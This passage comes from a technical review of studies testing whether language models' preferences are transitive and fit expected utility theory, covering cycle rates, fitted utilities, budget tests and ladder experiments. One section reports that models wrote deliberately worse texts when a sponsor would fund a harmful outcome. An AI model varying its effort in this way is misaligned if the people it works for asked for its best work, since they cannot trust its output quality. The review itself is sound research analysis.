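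The paper also estimates how often choices among sampled triples of outcomes form a cycle. Its text gives a rate below 1% for the largest models, but the value it reports for GPT-4o, a base-10 logarithm of −1.61, is equivalent to about 2.5%. The rate for random answers is about 33%. On a simple count, coin tosses produce cycles in only a quarter of triples, so the measure must work somewhat differently. The gap between GPT-4o and the random answers is therefore more informative than either number alone.

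More capable models were more coherent. Mazeika and colleagues found that models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, had more predictable held-out choices (a correlation of 0.76) and fewer cycles (−0.79 with the logarithm of the cycle rate). These differences come from training. Meta trained Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 405B separately, and neither became more coherent by answering questions. We therefore can't infer from these correlations whether repeated interaction would make any given model more coherent.

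Mazeika and colleagues tested whether a long context changes a model's preferences. They placed the questions after increasing amounts of software engineering material and tracked the fitted utilities of seven outcomes at ten points. The utilities hardly changed. But the added text contained no earlier choices, so the model had no previous answers to be consistent with.

### What averaging can hide

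When asked to choose between 3,000 dollars and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" regardless of which option was listed first. When Mazeika and colleagues raised the sum to 10,000 dollars, it chose the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to 1,000 dollars, it chose the car in both. They conclude that models express indifference by always picking the same letter. Averaging the two orders counts such a pair as an even split, and the fitted scales predicted held-out choices much better after this correction.

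The bias towards one letter that Buchanan and Foster found in GPT-4o could produce the same pattern. Averaging is reasonable under either explanation. It can also create an order where there was none, as in this invented example:

| Share of choices | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options in the original order | 90% | 90% | 40% |
| Options in reverse order | 40% | 40% | 90% |
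| Average | 65% | 65% | 65% |

In the first row, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The second row has the opposite cycle. The averages rank A first, B second and C third, and they even satisfy strong stochastic transitivity.

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two wrongs was morally worse. The wrongs violated seven moral principles, including loyalty and sanctity. The stories came in six sets, grouped by severity, and each model saw every set in two orders, which gave 60 sets of choices. The researchers read the probabilities of the two answers from the model's first token, before any reasoning.

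In 36 of the 60 sets, the more probable answers fit a single ranking. Coin tosses would produce a consistent ranking of seven items about 0.2% of the time, so the choices were far from random. But only 8 sets met a stricter test, in which the model gave at least 90% probability to the higher-ranked item in every pair, and 6 of those came from GPT-5.2. Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking or the pattern of violations in 26 of 30 comparisons.

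When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, the results formed a perfect ranking for four of the five models. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, that ranking matched none of the sets that went into the average. This averaging was more drastic than that of Mazeika and colleagues, since it combined different stories as well as different orders. A user normally asks a question in only one order, so they may get less coherent answers than the averaged scores suggest.

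### Counting cycles in a ranking

Researchers who use models to rank people or texts have an older measure of transitivity. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) applies it to rankings of homeless households for housing and of emergency patients for treatment. These rankings are judgments of need, which may differ from preferences, but the same mathematics applies to both.

Suppose a model compares every pair among n items, and item i wins s(i) of its comparisons. The number of cyclic triples is

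T = C(n, 3) − Σ C(s(i), 2)

where C(n, 3) is the number of triples and C(s, 2) is the number of pairs among s items. With four items that win 3, 1, 1 and 1 comparisons, T is 4 − 3 = 1. One item beats all the others, and those three form a cycle. The coefficient of consistency is then

ζ = 1 − T / T(max)

where T(max) is the largest number of cycles possible with n items. For four items T(max) is 2, so ζ is 0.5. In a large set, ζ is close to 1 minus four times the share of triples that form cycles, so random answers score about 0 and a model with cycles in 1% of triples scores about 0.96.

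Pokharel and colleagues also repeated the whole procedure and measured how similar the rankings were. Llama's choices were always the most transitive, as measured by the coefficient of consistency, but Qwen's rankings agreed most from one run to the next. DeepSeek was often in the middle on both measures. No conversation accumulated during the procedure, so it can't explain why different models came first on the two measures.

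Earlier work on models as judges of text found that cycles were common, and more frequent when the texts were close in quality. Close comparisons are therefore a harder test of transitivity than comparisons among unrelated outcomes.

### Lotteries on the fitted scale

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models value a lottery at the average utility of its prizes. They added lotteries such as a 50% chance of 100 dollars and a 50% chance of nothing, asked the models to choose between lotteries and other outcomes, and fitted utilities for all of them on one scale. Suppose 100 dollars has a utility of 0.6 and nothing has a utility of −0.2. The lottery's expected utility is then 0.2. If the utility fitted from the model's choices is 0.5, the error is 0.3.

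The average error was smaller in models with higher MMLU scores (a correlation of −0.87). The correlation was weaker (−0.68) when the prompt described an uncertain event, such as a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election, without giving probabilities. Mazeika and colleagues take this as evidence that models become more like expected utility maximisers as they grow, though the error could still be substantial in all of them.

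The test also assumes that distances on a Thurstonian scale match those that decision theorists measure with gambles. Thurstonian distance depends on how consistently the model makes the same choice, so two options that split 60 to 40 are close together and two that split 95 to 5 are far apart. An expected utility maximiser that always chose the slightly better of two options would have large gaps on the Thurstonian scale and small ones on a scale built from gambles. A large error therefore doesn't prove that a model violates expected utility theory. Direct tests of the independence axiom avoid this problem because they need no fitted scale.

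### Preferences that do not work as incentives

The fit is also good for models newer than those of 2024. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) repeated the fitting procedure with seven of them, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. For each model, it fitted separate scales for four kinds of outcome: saving the lives of people of different religions, people of different nationalities, and animals of different species, and government policies. Mean accuracy on held-out pairs was 94.4%, and the 28 scales ranged from 88.9% to 100%. These figures are not strictly comparable with GPT-4o's 92%, because each scale ranked outcomes of one kind, such as countries against countries, while GPT-4o ranked outcomes as different as kayaks and asteroid strikes.

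Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether the models would work harder for outcomes they ranked highly. Each model wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three other models judged the two texts without seeing the incentives.

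Excluding ties, the text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. The models could have done better work, because explicitly telling them to try hard improved quality in 25 of the 28 combinations, and the resulting texts won 76.8% of comparisons. They also responded to the sponsor, writing worse texts when it was going to fund something harmful than when the prompt mentioned no sponsor.

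A fitted utility can therefore predict what a model will choose without predicting how hard it will work. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) found a similar division in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* At the UK government's AI Security Institute, they tested five unnamed models on 72 entities that someone might donate to. For a subset of 36, they derived one ranking from pairwise choices and asked the models for another directly. The two rankings were very similar, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92. The queries were separate, so neither ranking could have influenced the other through the context.

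The models' preferences also predicted which entities they would advise a user to support (correlations of 0.94 to 0.98). When the researchers did not prompt the models to comply, the models more often refused to give donation advice involving entities they ranked lower. On a reading test in which correct answers would earn money for an entity, two models did slightly better for entities they preferred, one did slightly worse, and two showed no relationship. On longer tasks that required several actions, Slama and colleagues found no effect of preference on performance.

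Asking a model for donation advice is close to asking for its preferences, since both require it to compare two entities. The strong correlation between its advice and its stated preferences shows that the ranking holds when the question is reworded, but is weaker evidence that the ranking guides the model's actions. A model's stated preferences could therefore become more consistent without any change in its behavior.

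### Seven steps on a ladder

Testing whether preferences extend predictably to new cases is stricter than fitting a scale to a fixed set of outcomes. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) built such a test from the 510 outcomes they counted in *Utility Engineering*. They selected outcomes with a property that could vary in strength, and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse and three better versions of each.

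One original outcome was that a human is happy for ten minutes. At the bottom of its ladder, the person feels faint contentment, and at the top, a happiness more intense than anything they have felt before. Human reviewers found 35 ladders that needed revision. Another model, GPT-5.5, then judged whether each step was better than the one below, and 100 of the 146 ladders passed.

When the tested models chose directly between two steps of the same ladder, they picked the higher one 97.3% of the time on average. Ajayi and colleagues then had the models compare every step with 30 fixed statements from outside the ladder, such as saving one alligator from death. They asked about each pair 20 times, ten times with each option first, which gave 4,200 answers per ladder and about 420,000 per model.

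For each ladder and each fixed statement, the results form a curve with seven points. If higher steps are better, the model should choose them at least as often as lower ones. Ajayi and colleagues call a curve that never falls strictly monotonic. Two examples, similar to theirs, show the number of times out of 20 that a model chose the ladder statement:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
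| Passes | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 15 | 18 |
| Fails | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 9 | 15 | 18 |

The second curve fails because it falls from 10 to 9 between steps 4 and 5. The model prefers step 5 to step 4 when it compares them directly. It splits evenly between step 4 and the fixed statement, but chooses the fixed statement over step 5 by 11 to 9. No ranking fits all three results, even if ties are allowed.

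Some falls don't produce a cycle. If the last two numbers were 18 and 15, both steps would still beat the fixed statement, but the fall would violate moderate stochastic transitivity. Step 7 almost always beats step 6, and step 6 beats the fixed statement 90% of the time, so step 7 should beat the fixed statement at least 90% of the time. A failed curve therefore shows inconsistent choice frequencies, but not always a cycle among the majority choices. The share of failed ladders measures something different from the roughly 1% of triples that are cyclic in *Utility Engineering*.

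Across 16 combinations of model and reasoning setting, 59.5% of curves passed on average. Coin tosses would pass about once in 500 curves. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1% with reasoning on. For the three sizes of GPT-5.4, from the smallest to the largest, the results were:

| Share of curves | Never falls, reasoning off | Never falls, reasoning on | Significant upward trend, off | Significant upward trend, on |
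|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |

The middle-sized model did best both with and without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, scored 60.0% without reasoning, slightly above the full GPT-5.4 with reasoning. These results do not support the claim that coherence grows steadily with scale. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training a small model on a larger one's outputs might make it more coherent, but they did not test this.

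Reasoning raised the score at all three sizes, and the smallest model gained most. Among other models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Nemotron 3 Super gained only a few points, and GLM-4.5 Hybrid's score fell from 79.5% to 70.7% when it reasoned. Reasoning also differs from repetition, because the text a model writes before one answer does not carry over to the next question.

### How a good fit and a failed ladder can both occur

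A model can do well on one test and badly on the other because the tests use different pairs. Many comparisons among 500 unrelated outcomes are easy, and a rough scale is enough to predict them. The steps of a ladder are close together by design, so small changes in wording can move the model's choice as much as the change in outcome does.

The scoring also differs. Held-out accuracy depends on which outcome wins the majority, so a scale gets the same credit whether the model chose the winner 11 or 20 times. The ladder test depends on the exact frequencies and requires that they not fall at any of six consecutive steps. For illustration, if each step independently had a 92% chance of going in the right direction, only about 61% of curves would pass. A small error rate per step can therefore produce many failures, though the 92% is not an estimate for any particular model.

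The Thurstonian formula can itself produce a falling curve because it gives each outcome its own variance. Suppose the fixed statement has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Step 4 has a mean of 0.8 and the same standard deviation, so it should win 87% of the time. Step 5 has a higher mean, 1.0, but its standard deviation is 1.2, so it should win only 78% of the time. A single utility scale can therefore describe both results.

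Ajayi and colleagues found direct evidence of partial order. They fitted a formula to 80% of the comparisons on each ladder and used it to predict the rest. The formula ranked a comparison in which the model chose the ladder statement above one in which it chose the fixed statement about 92% of the time, compared with 66% when they shuffled the labels of the steps. The models responded to the quality of the outcomes, but not reliably enough to preserve the order at every step.

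### Whether the ladder test is too strict

A single answer out of 140 can make a curve fail. Suppose the passing curve in the example shows a model's true probabilities, and the model's answers are independent random draws. This model's preferences are perfectly ordered, but sampling error would still make its observed curve fall somewhere more than half the time. So a score of 60% could be compatible with a coherent order.

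Chance probably explains less of the actual result. Ajayi and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness, and report that models usually chose one side nearly every time. A fall is therefore more likely to come from a change in wording than from chance. This doesn't settle whether the remaining cycles are noise, but *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports violations of strong stochastic transitivity that no single order with independent noise can explain.

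Many of the falls were small. When Ajayi and colleagues fitted the closest monotonic curve to each set of seven points, it accounted for 93% of the variation on average. For the base version of GLM-4.5, which has had no training as an assistant, the figure was 96%, even though only 10.1% of its curves never fell. The researchers scored that model from its probabilities, so even a tiny decrease could count as a failure. The 10.1% figure may therefore exaggerate how much less coherent the base version is than the finished model.

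Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that some adjacent steps may also be too similar for a model to distinguish. They compare the models with an ideal score of nearly 100%, which people might not reach either. The results are good evidence against a precise and stable order, but they don't rule out the approximate order that Mazeika and colleagues found.

The test is too lenient in another respect, because a flat curve passes. A model that always names the first option would choose every step exactly 10 times out of 20 and get a perfect score. A model that always prefers the fixed statement would also get a perfect score, although that preference could be real. Claude Opus 4.6 had notably flat curves. With reasoning on, it had the highest monotonicity score but the smallest share of curves with a significant upward trend, 58.0%.

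This complicates the result for reasoning, which made both falls and upward trends less common in all three sizes of GPT-5.4. Some of the improvement may therefore come from choices that no longer change from step to step, rather than from a better ordering of the steps. The same problem would affect an experiment on repetition within one session, because a model that chose the alligator at the first step and repeated that answer for the other six would pass.

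## Whether models' choices fit expected utility

A transitive ranking of gambles can still violate expected utility theory, as the earlier questions about 3,000 and 4,000 dollars showed. Mazeika and colleagues tested for expected utility indirectly, using lotteries on a fitted scale. More direct tests look for choice patterns that expected utility theory rules out.

### Dominance and budgets

The independence axiom rules out one such pattern, and stochastic dominance rules out another. One gamble dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of winning any given sum or more, and a higher chance for some sums. For example, a 50% chance of $80 dominates a 50% chance of $20. An expected utility maximiser who prefers more money to less will always choose the dominant gamble, whatever her attitude to risk.

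Economists also test the choices people make within a budget. Suppose someone has 100 points to spend each day on meat and tomatoes. On Monday a unit of meat costs 1 point and a unit of tomatoes costs 2, and she buys 20 units of meat and 40 of tomatoes. On Tuesday meat costs 2 and tomatoes cost 1, and she buys 40 units of meat and 20 of tomatoes.

At Monday's prices, Tuesday's basket would have cost 80 points. She could have bought it and kept 20 points, so her choice on Monday implies that she strictly prefers Monday's basket. But at Tuesday's prices, Monday's basket would also have cost 80 points, so her choice on Tuesday implies the opposite. No utility function that rises with quantity can explain both choices.

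The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) extends this to chains of choices. If a chain implies that basket x is at least as good as basket y, the person must never have chosen y when x cost strictly less. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that a set of budget choices satisfies GARP exactly when some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function explains it. He also proposed the critical cost efficiency index, the largest fraction we can multiply every budget by without leaving a contradiction. A score of 1 means no violations. In the example the score is 0.8, because with 80 points neither choice implies a strict preference.

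GARP doesn't test expected utility. Suppose only one of two assets will pay, each is equally likely to be the one, and an investor always puts all 100 points into asset A. Her choices satisfy GARP whatever the returns. But if A returns 0.2 dollars per point and B returns 0.8, she has chosen a 50% chance of 20 dollars over a 50% chance of 80. A language model that always named the first asset would also get a perfect GARP score, even though it would choose a dominated gamble whenever that asset had the lower return.

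### The 2023 budget experiment

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave budget tasks to GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. In each set of 25 tasks, the model divided 100 points between two goods at randomly generated prices. The tasks covered four domains, in which the goods were two risky assets, money now and money in a month, money for the model and money for another person, or meat and tomatoes. The researchers ran 100 sets in each domain, for 10,000 decisions in total, and gave the same tasks to 347 people.

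| Chen and colleagues: average efficiency index | Risk | Time | Sharing | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, original wording | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| People, original wording | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.967 | 0.963 |
| GPT, prices restated | 0.901 | 0.884 | 0.698 | 0.894 |
| GPT, 11 listed options | 0.843 | 0.908 | 0.871 | 0.780 |

With the original wording, between 81 and 95 of the 100 sets in each domain had no GARP violations. Almost every simulated chooser that divided the points at random violated GARP, so the test was hard to pass by luck. The model also bought less of a good as its relative price rose, so it did not pass by always picking asset A.

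The choices became much less coherent when Chen and colleagues restated the prices. For example, "1 point returns 0.8 dollars" became "1.25 points return 1 dollar", which leaves the budget unchanged. In the risk domain, the correlation between relative prices and relative purchases went from −0.984 to −0.053, so the model had almost stopped responding to prices. The model's coherence scores also fell when it had to pick one of 11 points on the budget line. People's scores fell less under both changes.

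The risk tasks gave some evidence about expected utility, which requires a weight of one half on each of two equally likely payoffs. Chen and colleagues estimated that GPT put a weight of 0.508 on the larger payoff, compared with 0.618 for people. GPT's choices were therefore close to expected utility in the original wording, assuming that Chen and colleagues used the right formula for the utility curve. They didn't estimate these weights for the restated prices, because those choices were too inconsistent to fit a utility function.

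Later studies tested newer models, changed the positions of the options and checked individual axioms directly.

### Reading utilities from token probabilities

Buchanan and Foster used the match between softmax and random utility to estimate utility from a model's answers. With the temperature set to 1, their formula for a choice between two portfolios is

log( P(A) / P(B) ) = α + κ × (V(A) − V(B))

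V = μ − β × (σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in percent. The number β measures dislike of risk, κ measures how strongly a difference in value affects the answer, and α is the advantage of being listed first. The formula for V is an expected utility. If a return of x has utility x − βx², its average over all possible returns is μ − β(σ² + μ²).

For the seven open models, the researchers read the scores of the tokens "A" and "B" directly. For the five closed models, they estimated risk attitudes by asking each question repeatedly and counting the answers. All twelve models were risk-averse, with β between about 0.003 and 0.011. Suppose one portfolio has a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and the other has a return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%. The formula favours the safer portfolio when β is above 0.0057, so GPT-4o, with a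 β of 0.007, should choose the safer one, and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, with a β of 0.005, should choose the riskier one.

The formula explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the open models' scores. It fitted the closed models' sampled choices less well. The six axiom tests did not depend on this formula. Every model scored 1.000 for monotonicity and continuity, and the other scores were:

| Buchanan and Foster | Completeness | Reflexivity | Transitivity | Irrelevant alternatives |
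|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 1.000 | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 1.000 | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 1.000 | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.996 | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.902 | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.758 | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.970 | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 |
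| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.964 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 |
| GPT-4o | 0.998 | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 |

The reflexivity test offers a choice between two identical portfolios, and a low score means a strong bias towards one label. The transitivity score counts only triples in which the first two comparisons imply an answer to the third, so choosing at random would score about 0.5. Most of the models scored far higher.

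The perfect scores for monotonicity and continuity are weaker evidence of expected utility maximisation than the names of these tests suggest. Monotonicity meant favouring a portfolio with a higher return and a lower standard deviation. Someone who enjoys risk could reject that portfolio and still maximise expected utility, as Buchanan and Foster acknowledge. To test continuity, they changed a portfolio in steps from one the model ranked below a reference portfolio to one it ranked above. The model passed if it ranked some of the intermediate portfolios below the reference and others above it. The continuity axiom of expected utility concerns mixtures of gambles, which this test did not use.

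Position bias grew as the portfolios became closer in value. When the researchers swapped the two portfolios' places, the seven open models never picked the same position again in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was better on both return and risk. They did so 14% of the time when a higher return came with more risk, and 42% of the time when the two portfolios were designed to be about equally valuable. The bias therefore affected some of the trade-offs that the study used to measure preferences.

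The wording of the question also changed the models' risk preferences. Llama 3.1 8B had a β of 0.0091 in the original wording and 0.00015 when the same numbers appeared in a compact list. These values predict that it would choose the safer portfolio in the earlier example under one wording and the riskier one under the other. Its transitivity score was still 0.994 in the original wording and 1.000 in the list, so a model can rank options almost perfectly consistently within each format but rank them differently across formats.

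### Two kinds of independence

After reflexivity, the lowest average scores were for independence of irrelevant alternatives. This principle says that adding a third option should not change the odds between the first two. Buchanan and Foster added a portfolio C that was worse than both A and B on return and risk. Suppose a model favours A over B by 2 to 1 without C, and by 6 to 1 with it. The odds have tripled, and the score is

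2 / (1 + 3) = 0.5

If every menu had Gemma 4's score of 0.122, adding C would change the odds by a factor of about 15. With Llama 3.1 8B's score of 0.920, the change would be about 17%. In the example, the model prefers A both times, so the order of its preferences has not changed. Buchanan and Foster similarly conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable while their strength is not, and that the difference matters mainly when two options are nearly equal.

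The table gives only weak support for their suggestion that position bias and sensitivity to the third option are closely related. Across the twelve models, the correlation between the two scores is about 0.24. Gemma 2 had little position bias but a poor score for irrelevant alternatives, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the reverse.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives is different from the independence axiom of expected utility. The axiom concerns mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, while independence of irrelevant alternatives concerns adding an option to the menu. A chooser can satisfy either one without the other. Suppose a chooser's fixed utilities rank the four gambles in the 3,000 and 4,000 dollar questions in the way that violates the axiom, and softmax turns those utilities into choices. Adding another gamble to the menu never changes the odds between two existing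 ones, but the ranking still violates expected utility. Conversely, someone with expected utility preferences might make more random errors when the menu is longer, which would change the odds even though her preferences stayed the same.

None of the six tests examined the independence axiom, so the results support an approximate order among portfolios more than they support expected utility.

### Models that reason before answering

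Tak and colleagues tested the independence axiom, together with completeness, transitivity and continuity. Across model families and sizes, models complied with the axioms more often when they wrote out their reasoning first. The overall score combines all four axioms, so a higher score does not necessarily mean fewer violations of independence.

The researchers then studied one small reasoning model, Qwen3 4B, in more detail. They offered it a choice between a guaranteed sum S and a probability p of winning a larger sum G, and compared its choices with the difference in average payout, pG − S. The model switched from the guaranteed sum to the gamble almost exactly where this difference became positive. Its weighting of probabilities and its utility for money were both nearly linear.

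A model that always picks the option with the highest average payout will satisfy all four axioms, because maximising the average payout is a special case of maximising expected utility. High compliance may therefore show that the model can calculate average payouts, without showing that it has its own attitude to risk. This explanation is more plausible for the tests that gave the model an explicit goal.

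The model behaved differently when it couldn't do the calculation. Given a choice between a known 50% chance of winning and an unknown chance, with average payouts matched, it strongly preferred the known chance. If it still preferred the known chance after the winning and losing outcomes were swapped, no single set of probabilities could explain its choices.

Adding an emotion to the prompt changed the model's preferences further. When Tak and colleagues used a persona or short scene to suggest even mild fear, the model never gambled. This prompting reduced compliance with the axioms only modestly, so text in the context can greatly change a model's attitude to risk without making its choices much less consistent.

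In the portfolio experiment, Buchanan and Foster asked four models to explain their choice in writing before giving it. Position bias grew in all four models and changed direction in one. For Llama 3.1 8B, the fitted advantage of being listed first was equivalent to about 4.5 percentage points of expected return without written reasoning and about 14 with it. Of the four, only Qwen3 8B can also work as a reasoning model, so the result may not apply to the reasoning models that Tak and colleagues tested.

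### Asking for a value in two ways

Expected utility also assumes that a preference does not depend on how someone asks about it. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* with six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model read a description of a user's tastes and judged what that user would pay for flights, apartments or hotel rooms. Because these are judgments of someone else's preferences, they might be more or less coherent than the preferences a model states as its own.

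In one form of question, the model gave the highest price the user would pay for an item. In the other, it saw two items with their prices and said how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent. If the items are x and y and their prices are p and q, the two forms should be related by

price change = (U(y) − q) − (U(x) − p)

where U is the highest price the user would pay. Suppose the model says that the user would pay up to 300 dollars for a flight priced at 220, and up to 400 for a flight priced at 360. The first flight is worth 80 dollars more than its price and the second 40 more, so the price of the second should fall by 40. If the model instead says that it could rise by 20, its two answers differ by 60 dollars and favour different flights.

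Ford and colleagues asked 300 questions 15 times each and averaged the answers. For every model, they rejected the hypothesis that a single set of values could explain all the averages. Answers to the two forms of question differed by more than chance in 42% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the model, and clearly favoured different options in 2% to 12.5%. More repetitions would measure these gaps more precisely but would not close them, because the gaps are between averages.

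A separate test used only questions about pairs. If moving from A to B is worth 10 dollars and moving from B to C is worth 20, moving from A to C should be worth 30. The models violated this rule in 6% to 69% of comparisons, but they rarely reversed a preference. A model can rank A, B and C in a transitive order and still fail the test, because the amounts must also add up.

The errors left after fitting the best single set of values averaged 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, and 19% to 45% for hotels. Qwen 3.6 27B had the fewest statistically significant disagreements but the largest hotel errors. Its answers may have varied more, which makes disagreements harder to detect.

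The test assumes that a dollar always has the same value to the user. This can fail for someone on a tight budget, so some of the gaps might not be irrational. In experiments on preference reversals, the prices people stated also conflicted with their direct comparisons of the options. Ford and colleagues did not test people on the same questions, so their results do not show whether models are less consistent than the users they stand in for.

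### Costs recovered from diagnoses

In most real decisions, nobody states the probabilities, so a model's choice depends on both its beliefs and its preferences. An unusual choice could come from either. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by asking models for the probability that a patient had a disease and, separately, whether to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer.

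If p is the probability of disease, the expected costs are:

| Decision | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Diagnose the disease | (1 − p) × cost of a false positive |
| Rule it out | p × cost of a false negative |
| Defer | cost of deferring |

Suppose these three costs are 1, 4 and 0.5. At a probability of 30%, the expected cost is 0.7 for diagnosing, 1.2 for ruling the disease out and 0.5 for deferring, so the model should defer. At 60%, the expected cost of diagnosing falls to 0.4, making it the best choice. Yamin and colleagues found the costs that best explained each model's decisions, then counted how many decisions minimised expected cost given those costs and the stated probabilities.

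| Yamin and colleagues: share of decisions that fit | Costs the model reported | Recovered costs | Recovered costs, model's own probability in the prompt | Recovered costs, true probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% | 98.8% |

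The recovered costs explained most decisions, and they did so much better than the costs the models reported when asked. But a very simple policy can also lead to a high percentage of explained decisions. In some settings the models almost always deferred, which a cost of zero for deferring explains perfectly. For the same reason, it is hard to conclude anything from GPT-5's lower score with more reasoning.

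The models became more consistent when Yamin and colleagues put a probability in the prompt, even when it was the model's own estimate from a separate session. Reusing the model's estimate is a simple case of one answer carrying forward to another. With a probability in the prompt, the choices of GPT-5 with high reasoning fit expected utility in every case. But the models' choices now fit a different set of preferences, and they acted as if deferring were worse than before. Under expected utility, new information about a probability should change beliefs but not preferences.

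### Whether these experiments could show learning

None of these studies tracked axiom violations from one round to the next, so they cannot show whether models' choices move closer to expected utility with practice, as some people's do. Buchanan and Foster kept earlier questions and answers out of every prompt, as did Ford and colleagues, so the models could not learn within a session. Tak and colleagues compared answers with and without reasoning, and Yamin and colleagues compared different prompts.

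The 2023 budget experiment may be the one exception. Chen and colleagues sent each set of 25 tasks to the model "continuously, without interruption", but they do not make clear whether the earlier answers stayed in the context. If they did, some of the coherence could have come from the model following its own earlier choices. The researchers calculated only one score for the whole set, so we cannot tell whether the model was coherent from the start or became coherent along the way. They used the same continuous procedure with the restated prices, and the scores were much lower, so answering 25 tasks in a row was not enough to make the model's choices coherent.

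## Asking the same question in fresh sessions

A language model with fixed weights and no memory store cannot learn from answering the same question repeatedly in fresh sessions. Repetition can still make the model look more coherent, because averaging over many answers gives researchers a better estimate of the process that produced them.

### Why practice has no effect

Each fresh session starts with the same weights, text and settings, so an earlier session cannot affect a later one. A model may switch answers partway through its written reasoning, but the next session does not include that reasoning.

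These premises can fail. A company can replace the model behind a product name, change its hidden instructions or alter its default settings. For this reason, *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* used only models with public weights. A chat product may also save notes about its users, in which case its sessions are not fresh. If a model's answers become more consistent between January and March, the experimenter should check for these causes.

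When the premises hold, repeating the question improves only the researcher's estimate. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of naming A over B in every session. The share of sessions in which it names A will typically differ from 60% by about 11 percentage points after 20 sessions and by about 1 after 2,000.

Researchers can get much the same benefit without repeating the question. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had models score texts, say from 1 to 9, and read the probability of every score directly. Suppose two texts each have a 60% chance of getting a 7, but the remaining 40% is on a 9 for the first text and a 5 for the second. The most probable score is 7 for both, but the averages are 7.8 and 6.2.

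Averaging a model's possible answers, weighted by their probability, identified the better text more accurately than taking the most probable answer in 92 of 120 comparisons across different models, tasks and ways of asking. When GPT-4o scored texts separately and without written reasoning, averaging raised its accuracy on one standard test from 84% to 88%. Asking many times and averaging the scores would approximate this weighted average, so a gain from averaging is not evidence that the model has learned anything.

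### Noise and mixtures

Whether averaging makes choices look more coherent depends on why the single answers were inconsistent. Suppose first that a model prefers A to B and B to C, and independently answers each pair wrongly 20% of the time. Its answers form a cycle if only the comparison of A and C is wrong (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 12.8%) or if only that comparison is right (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 3.2%), for a total of 16%. If the researcher asks about each pair five times and takes the majority answer, that answer is wrong 5.8% of the time, and the cycle rate falls to about 5.5%.

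Now suppose the model has no single order. Each time it answers a question, it picks one of three orders at random, ABC, BCA or CAB, and follows it without error. The answers A over B, B over C and C over A then each have a probability of two-thirds, so all three occur together 8/27 of the time. The opposite cycle occurs 1/27 of the time, so the total cycle rate is 33%. If each pair is asked five times and the majority answer is used, each majority has a 79% chance of matching the more probable answer, and the cycle rate rises to about 50%.

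| Share of triples that form a cycle | One answer per pair | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One order, 20% errors | 16% | 5.5% | 0.04% |
| Three rotated orders, chosen at random | 33% | 50% | 88% |

Averaging removes noise but exposes a mixture of orders. The model hasn't changed in either case. Someone who asks the noisy model about each pair once will still get a cycle 16% of the time, however many sessions a researcher has already run.

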